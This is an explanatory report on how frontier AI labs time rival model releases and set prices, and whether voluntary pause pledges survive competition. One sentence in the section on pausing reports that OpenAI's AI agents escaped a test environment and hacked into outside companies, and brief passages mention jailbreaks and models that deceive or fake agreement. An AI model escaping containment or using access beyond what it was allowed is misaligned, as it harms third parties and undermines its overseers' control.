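# Rival model releases among frontier AI labs, and whether pledges to pause survive them

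## What is a pause pledge, and why does competition put it under strain?

A pause pledge is an AI company's public promise to stop or delay training or releasing a model if the model reaches a stated level of danger before the required safeguards exist. Several leading developers have made such pledges since late 2023. They also compete for customers, staff and investment, and often release new models within days of one another. To keep its pledge, a company may have to stop or delay work on a model while its rivals continue to train and release theirs.

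### The companies

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. At the end of 2026, the American frontier labs are Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it; Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini; Meta, which owns Facebook; and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, which older documents call xAI. *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (Moon, 2026) reports that the company changed its name in July 2026, five months after merging with the rocket maker SpaceX. A lab's flagship model is its strongest generally available one, and most labs also sell cheaper or specialised versions.

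The order among the leading labs changes quickly. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, combines several evaluations into one score, the Intelligence Index. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, overtaking Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. A model can fall far in this ranking without getting worse. Kimi K3, from the Beijing startup Moonshot AI, dropped from third in July to ninth by mid-September because American labs had released stronger models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

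The main Chinese contenders are Moonshot, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba, and estimates of how far they trail vary with who measures the gap and what they measure. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, put the lag at about six to nine months in late November, with the best Chinese model scoring 47 on the index. In May the US government's testing centre, CAISI, placed DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind and thought the gap was widening, though The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* noted that the gap on the Intelligence Index was fairly steady. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated a smaller lag of four to seven months for models whose files anyone can download, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. On any of these estimates, an American lab that holds a model back for a month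 faces a greater competitive threat from other American labs than from Chinese ones.

### From training to release

A model is essentially a very large file of numbers called weights. To train it, the lab uses thousands of chips to process data and adjust the weights until the model predicts and acts well. Further rounds of training shape how it answers questions and carries out tasks.

A lab can benefit from a model it hasn't sold to anyone, because its own staff can use the model long before customers do. This matters more now that models do much of the work of building their successors. Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

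Testing overlaps with internal use. Staff, and sometimes outsiders, probe the model for dangerous abilities and try to get around its safeguards. An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside the lab with nearly the same access as an employee. This access lets the evaluator examine how the lab trains its models as well as the finished models.

Labs can release a model with more or less restricted access. OpenAI offered GPT-6 Cyber, its most capable security model, only to customers it had approved. Anthropic built Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on the same base model, but gave Fable extra filters for requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and copying the model's abilities. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* explains that when a filter flags a request, an older model answers instead. The most open form of release is to publish the model's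 weights. A lab cannot undo this, and anyone who has the weights can train the model to stop refusing requests.

The deployment lag is the time between a lab having a model internally and outsiders being able to see or use it. During this period, rivals and the public know mostly what the lab chooses to disclose. In April 2026, for instance, Anthropic revealed that a Claude Mythos model it had not yet released could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. Outsiders would have known little about this ability if Anthropic had not disclosed it.

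### The form of the promise

Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes the general pattern: if a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place, and will delay release or development if necessary. X is a capability threshold, a stated level of dangerous ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards.

The worked example there concerns chemical and biological weapons. It involves someone with a college education and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spare, but no deep expertise. The model crosses the threshold if its advice would give that person a substantial chance, say above 10%, of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The lab may then offer the model only in a form from which a determined user would reliably fail to extract such advice, and it must guard the weights so well that a terrorist group would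 be highly unlikely to get them. A lab that can't do both should neither release the model nor keep a copy of it. Since nobody wants to train a model at great expense and then delete it, in practice this means pausing development when the warning signs appear.

Both safeguards are hard to build. Users keep finding "jailbreaks", patterns of dialogue that get a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse, and someone who steals the model's weights doesn't need a jailbreak.

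Finding out whether a model has crossed the threshold is no easier. The ideal experiment would compare how well novices could build the weapon with and without the model, but it would be too dangerous to run. Researchers can instead set laboratory tasks with a harmless substitute for the pathogen, which is slow and expensive, or quiz the model on biology and chemistry, which is quick. The quizzes are deliberately easier than building the weapon, so a model that fails them is probably below the threshold, but passing is only weak evidence that a model has crossed it. Labs can leave a margin for this uncertainty by introducing safeguards before a model appears close to the threshold.

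The Carnegie Endowment argues for making pledges before dangerous models exist, because people who disagree about the danger can still agree on what to do if it arises. Those who expect dangerous models soon get safeguards soon, while those who never expect them commit to little beyond the cost of testing. This is a good reason to sign a pledge, but it doesn't address what happens once the condition is met and one side has to give something up.

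### Pausing, delaying and pacing

Public debate conflates several kinds of restraint. A lab that pauses training stops making a model more capable, while a lab that delays release may keep training the model and using it internally. Delaying release guards against misuse by customers but does little to prevent theft of the weights or accidents inside the lab. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Delaying release would not have prevented this, because it happened during a test. OpenAI responded by pausing parts of its frontier-model development, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

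Pacing means slowing capability progress, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Support for pacing is therefore not support for a pause. A promise to pace is also vaguer than a promise to pause, because a training run has either stopped or not, but it is hard to check whether a lab is going slower than it otherwise would without an agreed measure of speed.

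The 2023 open letter and the model suspensions and delays of 2026 resemble kept pause pledges but aren't examples of them. The letter asked every lab to stop training systems stronger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* recalls. It came from outside the labs and set no capability threshold. In 2026, Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI delayed the full rollout of GPT-5.6 after government officials judged it similarly capable, Fortune (2026) reported. A lab's obedience to an order doesn't show whether it would have kept its own promise to pause.

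### Why one lab's restraint depends on the others

Suppose two bakers on the same street would both like Sundays off, but each cares enough about trade that opening is the better choice whatever the other does. If only one opens, that baker takes all the street's trade. Both therefore open and split the customers, although each would have preferred that both close. In game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, this is called a prisoner's dilemma. Each player does better by defecting (here, opening) whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual restraint to mutual defection.

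Suppose instead that each baker would rather have the free Sunday than the neighbour's customers, and opens only for fear of losing regulars if the neighbour alone is open. A baker who expects the neighbour to close will then close too. This is an assurance game, in which restraint is each player's best choice if it expects the other to show restraint.

An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. The prisoner's dilemma has one equilibrium, with both shops open, while the assurance game has two, with both shops open or both shut. In the assurance game, the bakers can get stuck in the worse equilibrium, with both open, just because they don't trust each other. A common rule is a limit that binds every competitor at once. One example is a bylaw closing every bakery on Sundays, which would keep both shops shut in either game if the town enforced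 it.

Axios describes the labs' position as "the classic prisoner's dilemma" because everyone might be safer if the labs slowed together, but a lab that slows alone risks defeat. The description fits an assurance game just as well, since a lab that slows alone loses out in both. In a prisoner's dilemma, a lab would press on even if it felt sure its rivals would slow, whereas in an assurance game it would slow too. Outsiders have rarely had a chance to observe which a lab would do.

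How much a pause pledge costs a lab depends on timing. It costs almost nothing while no model is near the threshold. The lab starts to give up revenue when it has a strong, saleable model but hasn't finished the safeguards. If its current flagship is still the best on the market, a month's delay costs it a month of the extra sales the new model would have brought, and most customers will wait. But if a rival has just announced something stronger, customers have somewhere else to go.

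The rival's announcement also weakens the safety argument for waiting, because one lab's restraint protects fewer people if a dangerous ability is already on sale elsewhere. A lab can sincerely believe this, and a company that badly wants to release will accept it easily. But the argument doesn't always hold, because if the rival's model has good safeguards, a second model without them adds a great deal of danger.

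Because of this worry, the Carnegie Endowment suggested that early pledges include an "escape clause", which would let a lab stop complying if a developer outside the system is close to building more capable models. This is a competitor clause, a provision that makes a lab's safety commitment depend on what its rivals do. It keeps the least careful company from winning by default, but it also lets a lab drop its restraint without breaking its word. In 2024 the situation seemed remote, since the few companies likely to build the next generation of models had all shown interest in commitments of this kind. Even then, Carnegie did not expect voluntary commitments to stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities. By July 2026, more than 1,200 frontier lab employees were describing "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" AI's acceleration, in a statement reproduced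 in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

The practical question is whether a lab will honour a pause pledge in the weeks after a competitor has pulled ahead.

### How a pledge can fail

A lab can break its pause pledge by carrying on when its own tests put the model over the threshold and the safeguards aren't ready. This is the failure most people have in mind, and probably the most embarrassing for the lab if the test results are public. If they aren't, or if the model is still only in internal use, outsiders may not find out for months.

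A lab can also rewrite its pledge before it binds, because the policy is voluntary and belongs to the lab. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) restructured its own policy. It said it was doing so before reaching the higher levels, partly because one company acting alone might find the safeguards at those levels impossible to implement. Revising a pledge can be reasonable. Those involved described the early pledges as experiments, and a lab that never changed a threshold written in 2023 would be ignoring what it had learned since. Still, a pledge offers limited protection if the lab can revise it whenever it becomes burdensome, so readers of a new version need to check whether the change loosened or tightened the pledge and what prompted it.

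Expectations can slip even when nobody edits a document. The forum post *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* imagines thresholds that a careful person might have written in 2020, such as AI that appears to deceive or to fake agreement with its makers' aims. It argues that models have since passed or nearly passed all of them, so companies should pause. However, it is easy in hindsight to pick thresholds that have already been crossed, and crossing some of them without disaster may mean they were too low. Even so, behaviour that would once have sounded like a reason to stop can become familiar before anyone has agreed what to do about it.

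The remaining failure is the hardest to see, because the lab keeps the pledge to the letter by judging that its model has not reached the threshold. Anthropic's account of its biology testing shows how much room there is for this. Its models now pass most of the quick tests, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the tests are not enough to establish that the risk is high. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic says that in doubtful cases it put the safeguards in anyway. Another lab, under pressure from a rival's launch, could conclude from the same evidence that the threshold was still some way off. It would not have broken its pledge, and an outsider without access to the tests could not tell whether the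 judgment was honest.

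## Do labs really release models in answer to one another?

Labs clearly take notice of one another when they decide what to release and when, which they must do for a rival's launch to put pressure on a pause pledge. But most of the evidence is about labs choosing when to release a model they already have, or moving staff to finish one sooner. No lab can build a frontier model from scratch in the hours or days between a rival's announcement and its own. Close dates also prove less than headlines suggest, because labs now release models so often that many launches would fall near a rival's by chance.

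### The launches of 2026

Leading labs released models close together on at least five occasions in 2026.

| Dates | Releases | Shortest gap between rivals |
|---|---|---|
| 5 February | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic); GPT-5.3-Codex (OpenAI) | Under an hour |
| Early July to 24 July | Claude Fable 5, relaunched in early July (Anthropic); GPT-5.6, 9 July (OpenAI); Kimi K3, 16 July (Moonshot); Claude Opus 5, 24 July (Anthropic) | A few days |
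| 1 to 3 September | Claude Fable 5.1, 1 September (Anthropic); GPT-6 Astra, 3 September (OpenAI) | Two days |
| 21 to 22 September | Grok 4.7, 21 September (SpaceXAI); Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) and GPT-6 Sol and Luna (OpenAI), 22 September | Hours |
| 9 to 18 November | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, 9 November (Anthropic); Gemini 4 Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon, 10, 12 and 18 November (Google); Qwen4-Max, 16 November (Alibaba); GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, 17 November (OpenAI) | One day |

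The most striking examples are the two days on which Anthropic and OpenAI both launched models. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) is dated 5 February, as is the Anthropic post reproduced in The Tech Outlook's *Anthropic introduces the Claude Opus 4.6 model* (2026). Anthropic went first and OpenAI followed within the hour, according to IBM's *A tale of two models, and the larger story for enterprise AI*. On 22 September Anthropic again went first and OpenAI followed shortly after, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI release cheaper AI even as safety fears grow*. Nolan (2026) points out in *What AI slowdown?* that the September models were more affordable versions of what the two companies already sold, not a major step up in capability.

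The July cluster is looser. Fable 5 first came out in June, so its July return was not a new model. Axios' *GPT-5.6 buzz builds with launch imminent* (2026) put that relaunch just days before GPT-5.6, and Willison (2026) noted that Opus 5 arrived on 24 July. The newsletter writer Ejaaz, in *It Doesn't Matter How Smart You Are*, recorded that Musk's and Zuckerberg's companies also released cheaper models around the time of GPT-5.6. Mint, an Indian business newspaper, dates Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra to early September, and The Business Index's *AI's Biggest Labs Are Racing So Fast Buyers Can't Keep Up* (2026) adds that Google and Meta had releases in the same week.

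TecAdmin (2026), a technical site, compiled the November dates from the labs' own pages and wrote that OpenAI "answered" with GPT-6.2. That may be true, but the ten days look busy partly because of where one starts counting. Google had already released another Gemini 4 model, Argon, on 13 October and given cybersecurity defenders a preview of Carbon later that month. GPT-6.2 Astra's training data also stops at 18 May, six months before its release on 17 November, so even if the release was an answer, OpenAI had started work on the model long before.

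Sullivan (2026), in Fast Company, counted the days between major releases. Anthropic's average gap fell from 46 days in the first half of 2026 to 26 days in the second half, as of late September, while OpenAI's rose from 46 days to 51. The time between wholly new flagships barely changed at either company, so Anthropic mainly sped up its releases of cheaper and more specialised versions. If each company released models mostly in answer to the other, I would expect the two averages to move together. They didn't, but I think this is only weak evidence.

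The second-half figures cover only twelve weeks, in which Anthropic made about three releases and OpenAI one or two, so one more launch would change either average substantially.

The averages also depend on which releases are counted. In *The Release Clock*, Segreto (2026) dated 67 releases from seven labs between March 2023 and mid-July 2026. He got much shorter gaps for the year to that point, averaging 29 days for Anthropic and 35 for OpenAI. Both had averaged more than 100 days in 2024. Across all seven labs, the average gap fell from 38 days in 2023 to 8 in 2026, but Segreto attributes much of that fall to new labs entering the field.

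### How often launches would coincide by chance

Suppose a lab releases models on random days, once every 26 days on average, regardless of what its rivals do. The chance that it releases nothing in t days is e^(−t/26). A launch within three days of a rival's falls in a seven-day window, which covers the day of the rival's launch and three days on either side. The chance of at least one launch in that window is 1 − e^(−7/26), or about 24%. The chance of a launch on the same day as the rival's is 1 − e^(−1/26), or about 4%.

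So if Anthropic releases every 26 days and OpenAI pays it no attention whatsoever, about a quarter of OpenAI's launches will still come within three days of one of Anthropic's. Adding more labs, each with the same average gap, raises the figure quickly:

| Number of rival labs | At least one launch within three days | At least one launch on the same day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 4% |
| 2 | 42% | 7% |
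| 3 | 55% | 11% |
| 4 | 66% | 14% |
| 6 | 80% | 21% |

The bottom row is too high for the industry, because most labs release less often than Anthropic. Segreto's figures give a more realistic estimate. If seven labs together release a model every 8 days, and Anthropic releases one every 29 days, the other six together release one about every 11 days. About 47% of Anthropic's launches would then fall within three days of another lab's by chance, and about 9% on the same day.

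The two-day gap between Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra is therefore weak evidence that one release was a response to the other. The November releases aren't much stronger evidence. With average gaps of 26 days, the chance that both Google and OpenAI release something in the ten days beginning with an Anthropic launch is about 10%, so a year with ten Anthropic launches should produce one such cluster on average without any coordination or rivalry. Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the testing company Arena, told Reuters that whenever Anthropic releases a model, the bet is that OpenAI will soon follow. At OpenAI's average gap of 35 days, someone who bet on "within a month" would win 58% of the time even if OpenAI scheduled its releases without regard to Anthropic's.

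The same-day launches are harder to explain as coincidence. By Sullivan's count, Anthropic released eight major models and OpenAI six in the 265 days up to 22 September. If all those dates were random, the expected number of same-day pairs would be 8 × 6 ÷ 265, or about 0.18, and the chance of two or more would be about 1.5%. Labs rarely launch at weekends, however, and allowing only weekdays raises the chance to about 3%. If both companies released only on Tuesdays, Wednesdays and Thursdays, it would be about 7%. The two same-day launches fell on Thursday 5 February and Tuesday 22 September. The February launches also came within an hour of each other, which makes coincidence even less likely, though this will sometimes happen by chance when two San Francisco companies keep the same office hours.

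These percentages somewhat overstate the evidence that labs react to each other, because people noticed the coincidences before calculating the odds. Seven labs make 21 pairs, any of which might have produced a striking match. We also can't tell from the dates who reacted to whom. OpenAI released second both times, which suggests it had a finished model and was waiting for Anthropic to move, but Anthropic might equally have heard that OpenAI was about to launch and released first. Labs often give some warning. OpenAI announced the date of GPT-5.6 in advance, and Altman teased GPT-5.2 the day before its release with a video of himself cooking with a lot of garlic, which was the model's internal code name.

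A more serious weakness is that a three-day window misses slower reactions. GPT-5.2, one of the best-documented cases of a lab responding to a rival, came out about 23 days after Google's Gemini 3. Release dates alone couldn't show that this was a reaction, because OpenAI averaged 52 days between releases in 2025, by Segreto's count, and so had about a 36% chance of releasing something in those 23 days anyway.

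### What insiders have described

OpenAI may have rushed out ChatGPT in answer to a rival. In mid-November 2022, OpenAI heard rumours that Anthropic was working on a chatbot, according to *Anthropic v. OpenAI*, a Reuters account in The Indian Express. OpenAI had considered launching a chat assistant in March 2023, alongside GPT-4. Altman told staff to get one ready as quickly as possible. One person recalled that they suddenly had two weeks to ship it, and ChatGPT came out on 30 November.

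If this account is right, a rumour brought the launch forward by three or four months. The account rests on unnamed people speaking more than three years later, and March was only ever one option. Still, there were four of them, and they described a direct order from the chief executive. Anthropic had trained its first Claude in early 2022 and was holding it back to do safety research, so OpenAI was hurrying to beat a product that its rival had chosen not to release. Restraint evidently does little to calm rivals who can't see it or don't believe it will last.

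Google responded to ChatGPT within weeks. In December 2022 the New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red" over the threat ChatGPT posed to its search business. SiliconANGLE's *Report says Google is panicking over threat posed by OpenAI’s chatbot* (2022) says chief executive Sundar Pichai had "upended" the work of numerous groups. Google reassigned teams to build AI prototypes and products ahead of a conference expected in May, according to 9to5Google's *Google at ‘code red’ over ChatGPT as teams reassigned*. Bloomberg's sources, cited by The Decoder, said that within months generative AI had to be in every major Google service with more than a billion users. Pichai later said he hadn't used the phrase "code red" himself, but didn't deny that somebody had (Fortune, 2023).

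Google was already working on a chatbot when ChatGPT appeared. Pichai said in 2025 that it hadn't been good enough to release at that point, and that in a different world Google would probably have launched it a few months later. The code red changed how many people worked on such products and how soon Google wanted them released. This matters for pause pledges because a lab that moves staff onto a product and sets a deadline makes it harder to wait, even before anyone runs a safety test on the product.

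Three years later the positions had reversed. Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025 to strong reviews, and on 1 December Altman declared a code red of his own in a memo to OpenAI staff. Drawing on reporting by The Information, Goldman (2025) describes in *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* how Altman delayed other projects, including advertising, to put more resources into ChatGPT. Altman also told staff that OpenAI would release a new model the following week and that it beat Gemini 3 in internal evaluations. According to Sun (2025), The Verge reported days later that OpenAI had moved the release of GPT-5.2 forward from later in December to the 9th. The model came out on the 11th, less than a month after GPT-5.1.

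Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told reporters that the code red had helped with the release of GPT-5.2 but was "not the reason it is coming out this week in particular". She said the company had worked on the model for many months (Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*). Executives added that outside customers, including Notion, Box and Shopify, had been testing it for several weeks, which would mean OpenAI had finished the model before Altman wrote the memo.

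The customers' testing is good evidence that OpenAI didn't build GPT-5.2 in answer to Gemini 3, which is consistent with The Verge's sources, who claimed only that the release date moved. Simo's denial that it moved is less convincing, since OpenAI had good reason not to look rushed and Altman had just promised staff a model that would beat Google's. But the shift was small, at less than three weeks if the original date was later in December. How much testing a lab can lose in that time is a separate question. OpenAI's alarm may also have been excessive. Windows Central's *Gemini 3 launch had less of an impact on ChatGPT* reports that Gemini 3 hurt ChatGPT less than Altman had feared, and that OpenAI expected to end the code red in January.

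There is little evidence that OpenAI hurried GPT-6 Astra beyond its launch date, two days after Fable 5.1. OpenAI did announce the model before most people could use it, as 9to5Google's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, ‘the world’s most intelligent and aligned model’* notes. It may have done so to take attention back from a rival, but Astra was also the first OpenAI model that the company classed as having critical cybersecurity capability, which is a good reason to start with selected customers. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says OpenAI's release pace had fallen behind its rivals', so if the company did hurry, it was trying to catch up.

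Rivals also influence what labs choose to build, over months rather than days. Around late 2024, Amodei redirected Anthropic's researchers towards reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, after seeing OpenAI's early success with them. OpenAI later put more resources into its coding product, Codex, when Anthropic's Claude Code became popular. Reuters reported both decisions, which probably mattered more to the direction of the industry than which lab launched a model first.

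### Other reasons for launching together

In July, the US government was at least partly responsible for when models were released. Anthropic had suspended Fable 5 because of export controls, and the administration had asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6. Altman said OpenAI made "many changes" after discussions with officials, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). Ejaaz wrote that the government approved access to GPT-5.6 customer by customer for two weeks. Because officials had held up both products, their release within days of each other shouldn't be counted as one company answering the other. The companies still competed after the releases, and Platformer's *OpenAI's big launch* notes that OpenAI's announcement listed tests on which GPT-5.6 beat Fable.

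Shared hardware is a plausible cause of looser clusters of releases. If several labs receive a new generation of chips in the same season, their training runs may finish around the same time. The release dates neither confirm nor rule this out, but chips could at most explain why two models were ready in the same month or quarter, not why two companies announced them in the same hour.

AI-assisted research could also speed up every lab at once. Anthropic says that by August its Claude models were leading 26% of its AI research and development work. But OpenAI was also relying heavily on AI agents by then, and its releases had become slightly less frequent, so this explanation doesn't fit the timing any better.

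Repackaging explains more. Once a lab has trained one large model, it can produce a batch of cheaper or more specialised versions for different customers, so Sullivan argues that release counts are an unreliable guide to technical progress. Goldman (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 amid a shift to rapid-fire AI updates*, describes a similar change in OpenAI's numbered models, which now arrive as frequent small improvements. GPT-5.5 came only six weeks after GPT-5.4. More releases mean more accidental overlaps, and they also make deliberate ones easier, because a lab with several versions nearly ready can release one on the day a rival launches. Repackaging and rivalry are therefore largely compatible explanations.

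Labs may also time releases with investors in mind. Arun Chandrasekaran of the research firm Gartner told Sullivan that labs time releases to protect market share, win business customers or shape investors' expectations. Harrison Rolfes of PitchBook, which tracks private companies, said that before listing on the stock market, Anthropic and OpenAI had to show that their spending produced repeated advances rather than a single breakthrough. On 22 September Anthropic was weeks away from its expected listing, which was reason enough to launch a model. OpenAI launched the same day, although it had postponed its own listing until 2027.

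Anthropic and OpenAI were partly racing each other even to go public. Reuters found that each had pressed its bankers for information about the other's plans, so much that some banks put up internal barriers between the teams advising the two companies. Anthropic announced on 1 June that it had filed confidentially to go public, and OpenAI followed a week later. A launch meant to impress investors can still be a response to a rival, because those investors are comparing the two companies.

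## What does a lab gain by answering fast and cutting prices?

A lab that answers a rival's launch quickly protects its future growth more than its current sales. Business customers can switch models easily, but in the launches economists have studied, few immediately left one lab for another. Still, business customers' spending is growing so fast that losing one early is expensive. Price cuts are harder to explain, because the available estimates suggest they reduce a lab's short-term profit unless its running costs have also fallen.

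### How readily customers switch

Many businesses use models through an API, which lets their own software send requests and receive answers. Switching can be as simple as changing the model's name in the code. OpenRouter, an online marketplace, makes switching even easier by offering hundreds of models through one connection. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) followed three launches on OpenRouter and found that use of each new model jumped at once and settled within a few weeks.

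*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025), a larger study of the same marketplace, found that the market leader changed often. Anthropic, Google and xAI each held the largest share at some point in 2025, and none of the ten most used models in December existed in February.

Yet a successful launch doesn't necessarily take customers from a rival. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of its predecessor fell by almost as much as use of the new model rose, while use of OpenAI's and Google's models barely fell. Use of Google's cheap Gemini 2.0 Flash grew quickly without any visible drop for other models. Demirer and colleagues looked at about 20 days on either side of each launch, so they would have missed slower losses. Such losses do happen, as when xAI's cheap Grok Code Fast 1 took a substantial share from both Anthropic and Google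 later that year.

Customers can also stay loyal to a model when a rival is cheaper and scores higher on tests. Labs charge by the token, a unit of text that is often a short word or part of a longer one. In April 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost $3 per million input tokens and Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $1.25. Gemini also scored higher on a coding test, but Fradkin found that programmers still used Claude more.

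Something similar happened in 2026 at Vercel, a platform that routes developers' requests to different models. Open models, whose weights anyone can download, processed 13% of its text in April and more than half in August. Anthropic still took nearly two-thirds of the spending, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. Developers seem to have moved only their less valuable work to open models.

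### Why it costs a lab to fall behind

GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 each led the test rankings for roughly a year, but no lab has stayed on top for long since. A lab's revenue now depends heavily on recent models. TechCentral.ie reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in one recent quarter came from models less than six months old. Many of those customers had moved from an older Claude to a newer one, so Anthropic wouldn't lose 80% of its revenue if it released nothing for six months, but it would be selling ageing models to people who are used to replacing them.

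A large company choosing its main supplier will compare the models on sale that month, so a lab that is briefly behind may lose the account for much longer. There is little public evidence on how often this decides a contract, but the sums are large. About 250 customers each brought Anthropic at least $10 million in the year to September 2026, and Sacra, a research firm, estimates that the five largest accounted for about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

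Anthropic also reported net revenue retention of about 900%, which means a group of customers who spent $1 million in one year spent about $9 million in the next. Growth like that can't last, but while it does, losing a $1 million customer costs far more than $1 million. Winning a customer doesn't guarantee that revenue, because customers mostly pay for what they use, as NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* explains, and can move their work elsewhere without cancelling anything.

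Investors also look to new releases for signs that a lab's spending is paying off. In its prospectus, the document a company publishes before selling shares to the public, Anthropic warns that any training run may fail. It also says its success depends largely on continuing to develop the most capable models, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Anthropic concedes in the prospectus that its caution about safety might make it advance more slowly than less careful rivals, TechCentral.ie reports.

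Recruits have reason to read releases the same way, because labs pay them partly in shares. Anthropic has set aside up to 2.95 billion shares for a new equity plan, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*. OpenAI also has a stake in how investors receive Anthropic. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* says OpenAI postponed its own listing partly to see how Anthropic's goes.

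In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the newsletter writer Mowshowitz (2026) finds another reason for speed in the company's prospectus. On his reading, Anthropic's core plan is to have its models build better models, and it expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. If that is right, pausing training would set a lab back much more than delaying a release, because the lab can still use an unreleased model for research.

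### How a lab can answer within days

To answer a rival's release within days, a lab needs a finished or nearly finished model in reserve, which may be an improved version of one it already sells. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* says that model's training data ends at 30 April 2026, and the data for GPT-6.2 Astra ends only 18 days later. The close dates suggest that the two models share much of their early training and that OpenAI was improving a model it already had. Labs sometimes test a finished model in public under another name. Before announcing GPT-4.1, OpenAI offered it free on OpenRouter as "Optimus Alpha".

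Once a model exists, the lab can settle its price, filters and launch date fairly quickly. It may also have a reason to wait, because a leading lab's new model mostly replaces sales of its own older one, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did, so releasing it early may bring in little extra money. After a rival's launch, releasing the same model can keep customers who might otherwise leave. This would explain how some labs respond to rivals so quickly without rushing training. It can't be the whole explanation, because Anthropic says each new version of Claude has increased its sales.

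Cutting a price is quicker still, since the lab doesn't need a new model.

### What the labs charge

Labs charge separately for input (the text a customer sends) and output (the text the model generates). Output costs more because the model produces it one token at a time but can process a prompt in a single pass. The table gives standard prices in dollars per million tokens for some of the main models of late 2026.

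| Model | Input | Output | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | $4 | $20 | Down from $5 and $30 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | $10 | $50 | Same as Fable 5 |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | $10 | $50 | Same as Fable 5.1 |
| GPT-6 Sol (OpenAI) | $2 | $10 | Half the price of GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | $8 | $40 | 20% below Fable 5.1 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | $2, then $4 | $10, then $20 | Introductory price ended 30 November |
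| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | $8 | $40 | Same as Fable 5.2 |

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives the Fable 5.2 figures, OpenAI lists the prices of GPT-6 Astra and both Sol models, and Forkast gives the earlier price of GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI twice set the price of its top model at exactly what Anthropic was charging. The ratio of output to input prices has also converged. In June, according to price data in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), output cost five times as much as input on Anthropic's models, six times on GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and eight times on GPT-5.2. Every model in the table now has Anthropic's ratio. Companies with different models and suppliers are unlikely to have identical running costs, so OpenAI and Google probably considered Anthropic's prices when setting their own, although a shared preference for round numbers may have contributed.

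The cost of a job depends on more than a model's list price. OpenAI says it trained Astra to finish tasks with fewer tokens and fewer retries, which would make it cheaper to use than another model at the same price. Discounts for text that a model rereads also matter, especially for agents that consult the same files hundreds of times. Anthropic charges $0.20 per million tokens for such rereading on Fable 5.2, while OpenAI charged $1 on GPT-6 Astra.

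### Lower costs or a fight for customers?

Some price cuts have a fairly clear motive. In May 2024, after DeepSeek released a very cheap model, several Chinese companies cut their prices within days of one another. Alibaba reduced the price of one model by 97%, and Baidu made two of its models free the same day. Running those models still cost Baidu money, so it was plainly trying to keep or win customers. Google's introductory price for Gemini 4 Carbon seems to have a similar motive, because a temporary discount is a way to get people to try a product.

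OpenAI cut the price of its reasoning model o3 by 80% in June 2025. The company said it had made the same model cheaper to run, but it was probably also responding to competition. The cut lowered the input price from $10 to $2, much closer to the $1.25 that Google charged for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The prices of open models give a rough idea of how much of a closed model's price covers the cost of running it. Anyone with enough chips can host an open model, so competition between hosts pushes its price towards its running cost. Demirer and colleagues found that open models cost about 87% less than closed ones with similar test scores, so running costs may explain only a small part of what a closed lab charges. The rest would go towards training, salaries and profit. The comparison isn't exact, since a closed model may be larger, or better in ways the tests don't measure. Still, it suggests that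 a lab has room to cut its prices before its costs fall.

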